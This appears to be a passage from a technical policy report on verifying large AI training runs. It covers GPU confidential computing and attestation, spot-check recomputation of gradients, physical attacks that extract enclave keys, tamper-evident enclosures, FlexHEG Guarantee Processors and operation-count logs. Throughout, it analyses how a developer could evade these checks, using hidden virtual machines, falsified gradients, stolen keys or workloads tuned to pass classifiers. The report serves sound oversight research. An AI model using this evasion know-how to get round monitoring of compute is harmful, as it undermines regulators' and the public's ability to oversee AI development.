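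A run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs far more than eight GPUs, and support for confidential mode is weakest at that scale. Clusters normally let a network card move data straight into and out of GPU memory. Confidential mode blocks this on the system that Asad and Grunseid tested, so data has to go from the GPU to its host, across the network to another host, and then to the second GPU, with encryption on the links between GPUs and hosts. They measured 3.5 to 10 gigabytes a second between host and GPU in different tests, compared with about 52 without protection. They didn't time training across several servers, so the overall slowdown is unknown, but it could be large. TDISP, a new standard for connecting devices to enclaves, should allow direct transfers again, though it wasn't yet available on their system and other hardware may differ.

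The evidence also has to scale. In the design of Chantasantitam and colleagues, each server could attest its own share of the dataset, and a verifier could multiply the servers' hashes together to get the hash of the full dataset. They leave the harder parts to future work, including how to handle a compromised server.

### Checking older GPUs by recomputation

Nvidia's A100 and V100 have no enclave, and data centres replace GPUs slowly. In *Towards TEE-Certified DP*, Ge, Qu and colleagues (2026) propose getting evidence from such hardware by having an enclave on the host check some of the GPU's work by repeating it. They designed the method to certify differentially private training, which limits how much a model can reveal about any one person by capping each example's influence on the gradient and adding random noise. The noise makes models worse, so a company has a motive to leave it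 out and claim to have added it.

The host's enclave keeps the authoritative copy of the weights, the optimiser state and the random seeds. At each step, the GPU calculates the gradient and commits to it. After the GPU commits, the enclave secretly selects the step for checking with probability p. If the step is selected, the enclave recalculates the gradient from the same data and weights and compares it with the GPU's. The enclave applies the updates itself while the checks wait in a queue, and certifies the model only if every check passes.

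Checking 10% of steps this way would give a 99.5% chance of catching a developer that falsified 50 steps, according to the same formula as in the replay schemes. Training took 4.4 to 14.9% longer on language tasks, whereas running everything in the host's enclave took 8 to 9.2 times as long. The tests used models with at most a few hundred million weights and one recent GPU, which the enclave treated as untrusted.

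The design also addresses two weaknesses of replay. First, the earlier schemes could miss a developer that trained elsewhere and inserted all the resulting changes in one step. The enclave rejects any gradient above a fixed size, even on steps it does not otherwise check, so the developer would have to spread the changes over many steps. Second, a developer could hide a small push within the numerical tolerance at every step. The enclave adds up the differences it finds on checked steps and aborts the run when the total exceeds a budget.

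Ge and colleagues tested whether a developer could train a forbidden model elsewhere and use false gradients to steer the certified model toward it. In their main tests, 50 false steps improved accuracy by at most 2.3 percentage points. But in an image-recognition test with the least noise, 120 false steps raised accuracy from 72% to 85%. A licensed predictor would have no added noise, so steering it might take fewer steps than in these experiments. A verifier therefore shouldn't assume that 50 false steps are harmless.

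The host also has to check steps fast enough to keep up with the GPUs. If an enclave with 64 processor cores is nine times slower than a GPU, checking a tenth of the GPU's steps keeps it busy about 90% of the time, so each GPU needs nearly an enclave of its own. The server that Asad and Grunseid tested had two host processors for eight GPUs. A verifier could check only 1% of steps, but the chance of catching at least one of 50 false steps would then fall to about 39%. Adding enclaves would solve this problem but cost more, and the verifier still wouldn't know what an untrusted GPU does when it isn't running the declared training.

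### Work outside the enclave

Attestation gives fairly strong evidence that a chip is genuine and runs known firmware, if the manufacturers are honest and nobody has extracted a key. With a good measuring program, it can also establish what went into a run and which weights came out. It gives much weaker evidence that nothing else ran.

The reason, according to Gloria Z, is that a report covers only one virtual machine, and the operator can start a second that runs a different model or skips all monitoring. Enclaves isolate virtual machines from one another, so a report from the first can't cover the second. She estimates that 100 GPUs, or 1% of a data centre with 10,000, could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 100 days, assuming that each performs 10¹⁵ operations a second. At a more realistic 40% of that speed, they would take about 290 days. But the draft treaties' limit for post-training is ten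 times lower, and the same GPUs would reach it in about 29 days at the slower speed.

The verifier also can't determine what a program is for from its signed hash. A program that trains a model to predict the next entry in a file has the same hash whether the file contains weather records or the agent logs from the earlier example. The dataset's hash would differ, but the verifier can't tell from that hash what the data contains. Somebody has to read the source code, confirm that compiling it produces the program that the hardware measured, and examine the data.

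In the scheme of Chantasantitam and colleagues, a trusted authority supplies the approved hashes, and the verifier compares the quote with them. Under a predictor licence, that authority would have to decide before the run which programs and datasets count as predictive. An enclave could help keep the data secret by running an agreed scan for recorded agent sessions and attesting only the result. The scan's reliability would depend on how well it recognised sessions that a developer had tried to disguise.

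### Requiring every chip to attest

Regulators could make it harder to cheat with hidden virtual machines by requiring attestation for all work on declared chips. In the tests of Chantasantitam and colleagues, the virtual machine had exclusive use of its GPU, so a developer with a similar setup would have to do hidden work on another GPU or at another time. A verifier could keep a list of every declared GPU's identity certificate and challenge each GPU at unpredictable times. Producing the two reports took about a second in those tests, so challenges every ten minutes on average would use less than 0.2% of a GPU's time, although 1,000 GPUs would receive 144,000 challenges a day.

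Developers would still need to account for what the GPUs did between challenges. Operators can reset GPUs and move them between virtual machines, and none of the fields that Gu and colleagues describe in the GPU's report records what the chip did earlier. Frequent challenges might make switching too slow to be worthwhile, but that would need testing. It would be better for Nvidia to add a firmware counter, signed by the chip, that records every reset and the amount of work done. Developers couldn't add this themselves, because the GPU accepts only firmware that Nvidia has signed.

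The rule would also have to cover everything run on the same chips, not just the licensed run. Every test, failed experiment and customer-facing service would need to run in an approved virtual machine. Researchers change their code constantly, so a regulator couldn't review each version. It might approve one general measuring program and let researchers run any code inside it, but the log would contain thousands of hashes of unreviewed programs. The verifier would have to choose some of these programs to inspect and replay, as in the schemes that use training logs.

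Confidential mode makes some of this accounting harder. Asad and Grunseid found that it disables Nvidia's detailed tools for profiling and timing work on the GPU, because the tools' readings could leak protected data. A verifier would want those readings to check whether a chip was as busy as logged. Gloria Z suggests other checks, including measuring power and network traffic and testing whether a GPU has a declared model in memory. She still lists the completeness of a developer's declarations among the problems that have no settled solution.

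Attesting every chip wouldn't remove the need to trust the manufacturers. Whoever controls their certificates could approve a false key and use it to sign attestations for a chip that doesn't exist. Intel and Nvidia are both American, and Gloria Z thinks a treaty probably couldn't rely only on manufacturers from one country. A domestic regulator might accept that risk, but it would still rely on secrets inside machines that the developer owns and can open.

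## Physical tampering and protective enclosures

A licensed developer owns its servers and can open them. In 2025 two academic groups disclosed attacks showing that physical access is enough to defeat the enclaves in such machines. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto et al., 2026) describes how someone with physical access to a current Intel or AMD server can extract secret keys from its enclaves. According to Intel, the other attack, Battering RAM, gave its discoverers access to protected memory on an older generation of server processors. In October, The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside research.

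These attacks matter more to a verifier than to most cloud customers, whose data sits in a guarded building run by a company with little reason to attack its own machines. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, explain that AMD's design depends on this, because it protects against a hostile cloud company that runs the management software but relies on the same company not to tamper with the hardware. A verifier can't rely on that under a predictor licence, because the developer owns the building, employs the guards and is the party under suspicion. *Proof of Cloud* puts the cost of such attacks below $1,000, which is too little to deter anyone who can afford a training cluster.

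With a stolen key, the developer could sign records of training that never took place, and a verifier using Chantasantitam and colleagues' system would still find that every hash matched. The evidence for the chip's firmware, the record of the run and the link to the output would all be unreliable.

### What the chip makers promise

Intel and AMD don't claim to stop these attacks. Intel says its memory encryption offers limited confidentiality and no integrity protection against attackers with physical capabilities. It advises anyone relying on an enclave to understand how well the machine's owner protects it, and its announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) didn't change this position. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations because physical attacks are outside the scope of its product. Battering RAM's discoverers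 confirmed to SecurityWeek that software and firmware updates can't fix the flaw behind it.

AMD's exclusion of physical attacks is slightly less firm in practice. In December 2025 the company released fixes for a different attack that requires physical access, though it maintained in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* that the attack was outside its threat model. Asad and colleagues also describe a new startup check that guards against one class of memory attack and reports its result in the attestation.

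Nvidia promises broader protection than Intel or AMD. In *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) aim to protect against "basic physical attacks", including some on memory connections, but exclude "sophisticated" ones. Their white paper, published two months before TEE.fail, leaves the protection of data in the host's memory to Intel or AMD. SecurityWeek reports that an attacker who steals the host's keys can also undermine the GPU's confidential mode.

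Locking the server room would not stop every attack. An AMD bulletin describes research that extracted secret key material from AMD's enclaves using only software.

### Vouching for the building

An ordinary attestation report identifies the processor but gives no evidence of where it is. *Proof of Cloud* adds that evidence with a trusted platform module (TPM), a security component that records which software a server loaded and signs the record. The cloud company certifies the TPM's key. The scheme checks that the enclave's measurements and the TPM's record agree, which ties both to one physical machine. This stops an operator from passing off an enclave in a private workshop as one in a guarded data centre. The paper describes a version built on Google's cloud.

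The scheme assumes that the data centre is a "disinterested, mutually trusted third party", on the grounds that a cloud company caught attacking its own machines would lose far more in reputation and future business than it could gain. This argument is fairly convincing if a licensed developer rents its chips from an independent company. It fails if the developer owns the data centre, because the party being verified would then be issuing the certificates. Google trains frontier models and also runs a cloud, so a verifier couldn't treat it as disinterested in its own licensed runs. Commercial reputation would also count for little if a government ordered the company to cooperate.

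*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) describes a simpler way to show who manages a machine. Every processor with one of the main server enclaves has a unique identifier. The organisation that manages the machine signs a certificate containing this identifier, and the verifier checks that the identifier matches the one in the attestation evidence. The extra check takes about 5 milliseconds and needs no TPM. The organisation can revoke the certificate when it sells the machine or suspects an attack, without waiting for the chip maker.

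Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can access the organisation's own machines, so a licensed developer's endorsement of its own cluster would add nothing. The ownership certificates that Intel has announced, which Flashbots' *Mind the Gap* welcomes as an answer to physical attacks, would add nothing either, because they identify a machine's owner and the verifier already knows that the developer owns the machine.

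The method could still be useful if somebody else signed the certificates, and Sakurai's design lets any organisation do so. A regulator could then certify only processors that its inspectors had seen sealed into an enclosure, and revoke a certificate if the seal later failed. This would also make a stolen key less useful. The chip maker's certificate ties each key to one processor, so a key taken from an unregistered machine would fail the check, and a developer trying to falsify the records of 100 registered machines would have to attack all 100.

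Rival states might prefer the Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of independent organisations that jointly maintain a registry of processors and their locations. Members may witness a machine in person or attach tamper-evident radio tags, and additions to the registry need a majority vote. Sakurai considers this burdensome compared with *TEE Anchor*, but for states that distrust each other, the shared control would probably justify the burden. However, a visit only confirms that a machine was in the right place that day, and the owner could open it later.

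### Seals, meshes and keys

The machine therefore needs protection between visits. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) surveys enclosures that could provide it, as part of a proposal to seal accelerators in with a separate processor that checks their work. It distinguishes tamper-evident enclosures, which show afterwards that someone has opened them, from tamper-responsive ones, which act when someone tries. Petrie and Aarne consider tamper evidence sufficient for verification, where the aim is to ensure that nobody can tamper with many devices unnoticed.

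The cheapest tamper-evident option is to use seals and round-the-clock cameras, as nuclear safeguards inspectors do. A seal needs a feature that the owner can't copy, such as a random pattern that the verifier photographs when fitting it. Otherwise, the owner could break the seal and fit a replacement. Petrie and Aarne note that some Cold War seals can apparently be defeated, but they think it would be hard to do this to a large fraction of the accelerators in a data centre without anyone noticing, especially if the verifier combined several kinds of seal and sensor. Data centres already have cameras, but a verifier would need some assurance that the developer hadn't edited the footage.

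A physically unclonable function (PUF) can derive a cryptographic key from the enclosure itself. Manufacturing leaves small random differences in every piece of hardware, and a PUF measures some of them to produce a secret number that serves as the key. For an enclosure, it could measure a conductive mesh embedded in the walls. Cutting through a wall would change the mesh's electrical properties, so the PUF could no longer reproduce the key, and the device couldn't sign attestation reports or decrypt its data. A verifier could discover this without inspecting the enclosure in person.

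The PUF needs no battery because the key comes from the structure of the mesh and isn't stored in powered memory. But producing the key may take seconds, and some attacks require a response within milliseconds. The key is also exposed while the circuit is using it, so designers would have to ensure that nobody could reach the wiring without first damaging the mesh. The measurements are also likely to drift as the mesh heats, cools and ages. The circuit has to tolerate some drift or honest developers will lose their keys, but too much tolerance could let a careful intruder go undetected.

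Active sensors respond faster. A circuit can continuously measure the mesh's resistance or capacitance, and other sensors can watch for radiation, lasers, abnormal voltages and sudden changes of temperature. Petrie and Aarne recommend a network of sensors that can each trigger the response independently, so that an attacker can't disable them all at a single point. The sensors also need a battery in case someone unplugs the machine. One prototype detects tampering by measuring changes in how radio waves travel inside the enclosure. When Petrie and Aarne wrote in April 2025, its developers had tested it only against metallic probes. Petrie and Aarne's roadmap begins with a project to build a tamper-evident enclosure for accelerators.

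### Erasing keys or destroying the chip

Once a sensor detects an intrusion, the simplest response is to erase every secret in the device, as the best commercial security hardware does. The US government certifies devices that store keys and perform encryption under Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 140. At level 4, the highest of the standard's four levels, a device must detect penetration of its casing from any direction and immediately erase its unprotected keys. It must also either withstand abnormal temperatures and voltages, which an attacker might use to disrupt it, or shut down safely.

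Petrie and Aarne counted four level 4 devices on sale, made by IBM and Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken them, although researchers broke an older IBM model. This record is encouraging but hard to interpret, because the makers publish little about their defences and a successful attacker might keep quiet. Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably defeat even the best current enclosures.

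The certificate also covers a narrower problem than the one here. A bank's key-storage device is worthless to a thief once the keys are gone, but an accelerator with no keys can still multiply matrices. A developer that opened the enclosure might therefore lose the ability to sign reports but keep all of its computing power. This may be acceptable for verification if someone notices. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each accelerator send a frequent "all OK" signal and that inspectors investigate any that stops sending it.

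To stop a developer that breaks the rules openly, the enclosure would have to disable the accelerator permanently. Petrie and Aarne describe three ways:

- Capacitors could store charge during normal operation and release it into the chip as a damaging surge. This needs no change to the main chip, so it suits existing hardware.
- Designers could spread thousands or millions of antifuses through the chip. These are tiny connections that start open and close permanently under high voltage, and closing them in the wrong pattern would make the chip inoperable. Manufacturers would have to build them into new designs.
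- A small amount of heat-producing material on the chip's surface could destroy critical parts. This is the most experimental of the three.

A PUF could achieve something similar by encrypting firmware that the accelerator needs in order to run. But if every accelerator uses the same firmware, an attacker with one unencrypted copy could get any of them running again, and a single employee of the manufacturer could leak that copy.

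Permanent disablement also means that a false alarm ends the use of a working accelerator. If one accelerator in a thousand wrongly detected tampering each year, a company with 100,000 of them would lose 100 annually. A saboteur could also try to set off the sensors deliberately. Key erasure seems better for a predictor licence, where the main task is to check what happened. The case for permanent disablement is stronger if the licence has to prevent a developer from seizing its own chips for a prohibited run.

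### Heat and the size of the enclosure

Cooling may be the hardest engineering problem. An Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, about as much as a small electric heater, and all of it has to pass through or around the protective enclosure.

The barrier can fit between the chip and its cooling pad, where it must be very thin and conduct heat very well. It can also enclose the cooling pad, in which case coolant has to flow inside the enclosure. An air-cooled enclosure needs openings, and Petrie and Aarne suggest filling them with a metallised foam that blocks any straight path to the chip, and using radio sensors to detect changes in the foam's shape. With liquid cooling, the pipes could pass through the wall with a similar barrier inside them. Alternatively, the liquid could circulate in a closed loop inside the enclosure and transfer its heat to a second loop at the wall, so no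 coolant would cross the wall.

Larger enclosures are quicker to design because they can follow standard tray or rack dimensions instead of fitting tightly around a particular chip. But they are harder to keep shut, since every repair requires opening them. The table assumes, for illustration, that each accelerator has a 5% chance of failing within a year.

| What the enclosure contains | Heat from the accelerators | Chance of at least one failure in a year | Enclosures to open to reach 100 accelerators |
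|---|---|---|---|
| One accelerator | 1.2 kW | 5% | 100 |
| A server tray with eight | 9.6 kW | 34% | 13 |
| A rack with 72 | 86 kW | 98% | 2 |

The developer could include spares and leave broken accelerators in place. On this assumption, a rack of 72 would have three or four failures a year, so eight spares would nearly always be enough for one year, but it would have about 13 failures over four years. Spares also work better in Nvidia's 72-chip racks, where accelerators connect through central switches and the rest can keep working without a failed one, than in Google's TPU grids, where one failure disrupts the routes between others.

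Data that leaves an enclosure needs encryption, because otherwise someone could read or alter it on the cable. An enclosure around a single accelerator would need to encrypt everything on the chip's fast links to other accelerators. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that this would take computing work equal to about 3% of an H100's capacity. If the enclosure were a rack that contained all the fast links, only traffic to the wider network would need encryption, which would take about 0.5% by the same estimate.

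Enclosing only the accelerator has a further drawback if the verifier relies on today's enclaves, because the host processor and its memory, which the 2025 attacks targeted, would be outside the enclosure. To protect the current form of attestation, the enclosure must cover at least the whole server tray, including the host. A single-chip enclosure would make more sense if the accelerator, or a processor sealed in with it, could produce all the evidence without the verifier having to trust the host. Petrie and Aarne also see value in using both sizes, since an outer enclosure makes it harder to bring tools near the inner one.

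### What 300 inspections would find

If the enclosures are tamper-evident, the verifier can inspect a random sample, using the same sample size calculation as for the chips in Shavit's scheme. If a developer has opened 1% of its enclosures, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

The calculation assumes that inspectors always recognise an opened enclosure when they see one. If they recognise only a share r of them, and the developer has opened a fraction f, the chance that n inspections find nothing is

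(1 − fr)ⁿ.

With f at 1%, imperfect recognition has a large effect:

| Opened enclosures that inspectors recognise | Chance that 300 inspections find at least one | Inspections needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 299 |
| 50% | 78% | 598 |
| 10% | 26% | 2,995 |

Even this table is optimistic, because it assumes that each inspection has an independent chance of detecting tampering. The developer would probably use the same technique on every enclosure. If that technique leaves no visible trace, inspectors will miss every opened enclosure, and examining 3,000 is no better than examining 300. Suppose the verifier thinks there is an even chance that the developer has such a technique, and that inspectors would otherwise recognise every opened enclosure. The chance of detection is then about 48% with 300 inspections and cannot exceed 50% with any number. That would still deter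 a developer that stops cheating at a 20% risk of discovery, but not one that would accept a 90% risk.

A verifier can test its inspectors by having a separate team secretly open some enclosures and mix them with untouched ones. If the team opened 30 enclosures and the inspectors identified all of them, the verifier could be 95% confident that inspectors would detect at least 90% of tampering done with the team's methods. It would learn little about methods the team didn't think of, and a large company or a state would have years to find one. The test should also measure false alarms. If inspectors wrongly flagged 1% of intact enclosures, a sample of 300 would produce about three false alarms alongside the three real cases expected, and the developer could plausibly dismiss all six as wear and tear.

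The developer might also open fewer than the assumed 1% of its enclosures. As calculated earlier, 100 GPUs could reach the draft treaties' limit for post-training in about a month. In a fleet of 100,000 individually sealed accelerators, those GPUs would make up only 0.1%, and 300 perfect inspections would have about a 26% chance of finding at least one of them. The verifier would need to inspect about 3,000 accelerators for a 95% chance.

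PUFs and "all OK" signals avoid the sampling problem, because a verifier can query every enclosure every day. But if an intruder gets in without disturbing the mesh, the enclosure will still pass every query. A sensible addition would be to completely dismantle a few randomly chosen enclosures in a laboratory each year. The developer would lose some working hardware, but the laboratory might find traces of tampering that neither the mesh nor a visiting inspector could detect.

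## FlexHEG: a processor that checks declared workloads

An intact enclosure shows that nobody has opened the hardware, but not what the accelerator inside has computed. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) are a proposal to provide evidence of the computation by sealing a second, smaller processor in with the accelerator. This Guarantee Processor would monitor the accelerator's work, check it against agreed rules and sign a certificate of the result. A licensed developer could give the certificate to a regulator or a rival state without revealing its code, data or weights.

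David Dalrymple, a researcher also known as davidad, developed the original concept. The main parts appear in *flex HEGs memo* (2024): a secure processor, a gate that the accelerator's instructions must pass through, and firmware that several parties must approve. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) worked these parts into a design in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. They then set out the full proposal in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), the first part of a report for the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds speculative research. Dalrymple and his co-author Nora Ammann had listed ARIA as their affiliation in 2024, so the agency was commissioning a study of its own staff's idea.

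Dalrymple originally wanted chips to enforce internationally agreed rules on their own, without reporting to any authority or revealing their location. Petrie and colleagues concluded that early versions probably couldn't do this. A chip can't detect malicious intent, nobody can yet define many safety properties precisely enough for a chip to check them, and new hardware wouldn't deserve that much trust. Their broader version lets owners use the device purely for verification, which is closer to what a predictor licence requires.

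### What the Guarantee Processor would sign

The Guarantee Processor would produce "receipts", signed records of what data an accelerator processed and how. It could combine receipts from many devices into broader, less revealing ones. For example, if three devices report how many operations each contributed to a model, the combined receipt can include only the total, or only confirmation that the total is below a legal limit. For a licensed predictor, the final receipt might record that a model with a certain hash was trained from random starting weights on an approved dataset using an approved procedure. This receipt would support both the record of the run and the output link.

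FlexHEG could also help with full accounting. Remote attestation is weak at this because an operator can start a second virtual machine. A Guarantee Processor would monitor its accelerator whatever program was running. The processor could also record when the accelerator was idle or offline, so the developer could account for the whole capacity of its declared accelerators.

The Guarantee Processor could draw on the accelerator's memory, instructions, network traffic, performance counters and power use. Petrie and Aarne recommend combining several of these, because a cheater would have to falsify all of them consistently. They would also like the processor to be powerful enough to repeat the work of one of the 192 parallel computing units in an Nvidia Blackwell chip, or about 0.5% of the chip's work.

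Petrie and colleagues think receipts could in principle show whether a developer used reinforcement learning, but they doubt that knowing this alone would be very useful. It would be more useful under a licence that exempts only predictors.

### The interlock

If the Guarantee Processor only sits beside the accelerator, someone could falsify the readings before they reach it. Petrie and Aarne therefore propose an interlock, a component on the only path for data and instructions into the accelerator. The developer couldn't bypass it without cutting off the accelerator's inputs. The verifier also wouldn't need to trust or understand the accelerator's internal design, which would make it easier to use the same checker with different makes of chip.

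The interlock matters most for large runs, because a single accelerator mostly multiplies matrices whatever the cluster is doing, and the flow of data between accelerators reveals more about the workload. To control that flow, the operator would first declare which devices will communicate. Each Guarantee Processor would look up the public keys of the devices it will send data to, generate a session key and send them an encrypted copy. Devices outside the declared cluster couldn't read the traffic. However, each device uses the same session key for all its recipients, so an attacker who breaks into one device could read and forge messages from every device that sends to it. Occasional signatures with the sender's private key would limit the forgery.

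An interlock closer to the chip can observe more but has to work faster. Petrie and Aarne estimated the overhead of encryption by assuming 75 operations per byte and comparing the total with the 1.98 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations an H100 can perform each second. This produced the figures given earlier for enclosures and a higher one for memory traffic.

| Traffic to encrypt | Gigabytes a second | Operations a second | Share of an H100's computing power |
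|---|---|---|---|
| Between the chip and its memory | 3,000 | 2.25 × 10¹⁴ | 11.4% |
| NVLink, the fast links between accelerators | 900 | 6.75 × 10¹³ | 3.4% |
| PCIe, the route to the wider network | 128 | 9.6 × 10¹² | 0.5% |

They round the first two figures to 11% and 3%, and the arithmetic is correct. The assumed 75 operations per byte is slightly low, because their encryption method needs about 56, which they round down to 50 before adding half as much again for authentication. Without that rounding, the shares would be 12.7% for memory and 3.8% for NVLink. More importantly, the H100's headline speed applies to matrix multiplication, and the circuits that do it can't perform encryption. The percentages are therefore a rough guide to the size and power of a dedicated encryption circuit, not to how much training would slow down.

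### The network-card version

Petrie and Aarne think the most promising part for outsiders to modify is the network interface card, which connects a server to the rest of the cluster. The latest cards have programmable processors and can handle 800 gigabits a second with built-in encryption. Amazon already uses its own cards as a security boundary between customers and fits them in Nvidia's racks. A third party could therefore build a FlexHEG card without redesigning the accelerator, although data-centre operators would have to help install it and might have to replace their own network software. A processor built into the accelerator would be more secure but would take years longer to reach most data centres.

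The drawback is that some data may bypass the network card. In Nvidia's 72-chip racks, the accelerators exchange data over NVLink without using the cards that connect racks to one another. A separate network carries checkpoints and connects the rack to the internet. The verifier would need interlocks on both this network and the one between racks, and still couldn't observe traffic within the rack, which could support a prohibited run. At the H100 speed used earlier, 72 accelerators would reach the draft treaties' post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP in about 40 days, and newer chips would take less time.

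The card could fill part of this gap by reading the accelerator's memory directly. But Petrie and Aarne warn that these readings pass through several components, where a sophisticated attacker might falsify them. When they wrote in April 2025, Nvidia's confidential computing mode also blocked other companies' devices from reading the memory directly. Unless Nvidia changes this, a verifier couldn't combine Nvidia's attestation with independent memory readings.

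### Logs and automatic scans

The Guarantee Processor also needs a way to decide whether the work it observes complies with the rules. The simplest approach is to leave that decision to human auditors and use the device only to keep reliable logs. The logs would include hashes of memory snapshots, as in Shavit's scheme, and perhaps network traffic and the kernels (small programs) that the accelerator runs. A predictor licence could require the developer to explain the logs whenever an auditor asked. To protect its latest methods, the developer might release the logs after a delay, or only after an incident.

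Auditors can make judgements that software can't, such as whether a dataset teaches prediction or action. But skilled engineers would need a lot of time to rule out a workload subtly designed to mislead them, and the auditors would learn trade secrets. Petrie and colleagues suggest letting the verifier's representative study the records in a controlled room and take away only what they can remember, though an expert could remember quite a lot.

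An automatic scan would keep the details on the device. Software on the Guarantee Processor would classify the workload from its power use, memory use, communication patterns and perhaps its kernels. Reinforcement learning might have a recognisable pattern because it alternates between generating text and updating weights. Generating text one token at a time tends to move more data from memory per calculation than training does. A licence could therefore require the scan to find no sustained text generation outside declared tests.

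An honest developer might trigger the scan by testing its predictor heavily, and would then have to either fail the check or reveal its work. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the developer could demonstrate the false alarm on a harmless workload instead. A dishonest developer could keep adjusting a forbidden workload until it passed the scan. Keeping the classifier secret would make this harder, but rival states are unlikely to accept secret software on their chips.

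Petrie and Aarne's best answer is to update the classifier periodically and use it to rescan old logs. A covert adversary would then have to fool future versions as well as the current one. The developer could avoid the problem by generating the text on undeclared machines, because the declared accelerators would then perform only training.

### Declared compute graphs

Petrie and Aarne recommend putting the most ambitious research into a method that relies on the developer's declarations. The developer would describe each operation and data transfer, and the system would assemble these claims into a compute graph showing how every block of data came from earlier ones. The developer could declare the whole graph before the run (a static declaration) or each operation as it happens (a dynamic declaration). Some models need dynamic declarations because their data determines which operations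 come next. Mixture-of-experts models, for example, send each piece of text through only some parts of the network.

A predictor licence could use the graph to enforce the condition suggested earlier, that every training batch come from a dataset the developer committed to before the run. This would rule out ordinary reinforcement learning, but not training on records of successful agents, as in the example of the computer logs.

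The Guarantee Processor would also have to check that the accelerator performed the declared operations. Petrie and Aarne propose recalculating a random part of each result, which can take very little computation. For example, multiplying two 8,192 by 8,192 matrices takes about 1.1 trillion operations, but recalculating one entry of the result takes only about 16,000. By the same formula as for sampling chips, 299 random checks would have a 95% chance of catching an accelerator that returned false values for 1% of the entries, and would take less than a thousandth of 1% of the original operations. As in the replay schemes, the developer must not know in advance which entries the processor will check, and the comparison has to allow for rounding.

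It may be harder to get genuine inputs and outputs from the accelerator's memory before it overwrites them. Correct results also don't rule out undeclared work between the declared operations. To rule that out, the verifier would need to know how long each operation should take, which again would give a developer a reason to understate the accelerator's speed.

One theoretical objection is that software can't reliably judge other software. Rice's theorem (1953) proves that for any non-trivial property of what programs compute, no algorithm can give the right answer for every possible program. Petrie and Aarne say it's unclear how much this matters for AI workloads. They argue that a dynamic graph avoids the problem because it records the operations that took place, so there is no need to predict which branch a program will take. A fixed graph also describes a finite calculation, not an arbitrary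 program. The theorem therefore isn't a serious obstacle to checking the graph, though the verifier still needs a definition of "predictive" that software can test.

### How large the graph would be

Petrie and Aarne assume that each accelerator runs about 10 kernels a second and that each kernel takes a kilobyte to describe. One accelerator would then produce 10 kilobytes of log a second, and 100,000 would produce a gigabyte. A million would produce 10 gigabytes a second, which they say is faster than a solid-state drive can record. They conclude that no single device could hold the graph for a large cluster, so the devices would have to analyse it together.

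The arithmetic is right, but 10 kernels a second is probably too low. At 40% of its peak speed, an H100 would finish the matrix multiplication described above in under three milliseconds, or more than 350 a second. At that rate, 100,000 accelerators would produce about 36 gigabytes of log a second, though the logs should compress well because training repeats nearly the same sequence of kernels at every step. Local storage also looks manageable. Over a 29-day run, each accelerator would produce about 25 gigabytes at Petrie and Aarne's assumed rate and about 900 gigabytes at the higher rate, before any compression.

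### Restricted programming frameworks

Developers could instead have to use an approved programming framework, the software that sends their work to the accelerators. For a predictor licence, the framework's only training function might take a pre-approved dataset, calculate the prediction error and update the weights. The framework would have no functions for generating text, scoring it or training on the results. The device would seldom raise false alarms, because developers couldn't easily write a forbidden program.

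This would heavily burden general research, where people constantly change their methods. It seems more reasonable for a licensed run, since the developer must declare the method beforehand anyway. The main risk is a flaw in the framework that lets a developer run other operations. Petrie and Aarne suggest adapting existing frameworks such as PyTorch, but acknowledge that its programmers didn't originally design it to be secure. A small framework written for the purpose would be easier to inspect.

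### Counting the operations behind a model

Petrie and Aarne work out in detail how to count every operation that could have influenced a piece of data, such as a final set of weights. This count would help test a licensed run because a verifier can estimate how many operations the declared training should need. A common rule of thumb is six operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. A model with 70 billion weights trained on 2.4 trillion tokens would need about 10²⁴ operations, so a hidden post-training stage of 10²³ operations would increase the count by 10%.

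The count works as follows:

1. The operator switches each accelerator off and on again to clear its memory.
2. Each interlock creates a new session number, sets its count to zero and starts counting the operations of its own accelerator.
3. When an accelerator sends data, the interlock attaches its whole log, which lists every known source and the number of operations from each.
4. The receiving interlock adds any new sources to its own log. If a source is already there, it keeps the higher number.

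Each interlock needs the whole list because a single running total would count some work twice. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which performs another 1,000 and sends its result back.

| Event | Log by source | Single running total |
|---|---|---|
| A performs 2,000 operations | A's log: A 2,000 | A's total: 2,000 |
| B receives A's result | B's log: A 2,000 | B's total: 2,000 |
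| B performs 1,000 operations | B's log: A 2,000, B 1,000 | B's total: 3,000 |
| A receives B's result | A's log: A 2,000, B 1,000 | A's total: 2,000 + 3,000 = 5,000 |

The true total is 3,000. The log by source gives the right answer because it records that 2,000 of the operations behind B's result were A's own. In training, accelerators exchange gradients at every step, so the error in a single running total would grow extremely fast.

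Each entry needs 16 bytes for the session number and 12 for the count, so a log of a million sources takes about 28 megabytes, which Petrie and Aarne round to 30. For 1,000 accelerators, the log would be 28 kilobytes. Entries for outside data would be larger because they include a 32-byte hash. Petrie and Aarne consider 30 megabytes insignificant beside the gigabytes that accelerators typically exchange. But the log travels with every transfer, so it would double the size of a 30-megabyte message. Clusters that send many small messages would need intermediate devices to summarise the log, as Petrie and Aarne suggest.

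The comparison with the expected total is less precise than the count itself. Developers often save memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them later, which can increase the work by up to about a third. A developer could cite this recalculation to explain away a 10% excess, unless the verifier also had the compute graph. Petrie and Aarne also note that the count may miss work on messages that an accelerator never sends, such as failed attempts at generating examples of reasoning. Reinforcement learning can involve many failed attempts, so the count might understate the work behind a hidden stage.

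### Earlier computation in outside data

Every training run needs outside data, and a developer could use that data to bring in the results of an earlier run. For example, a file labelled as training data might contain the weights of a finished agent. The interlock would count the operations that loaded the file but not those that trained the agent.

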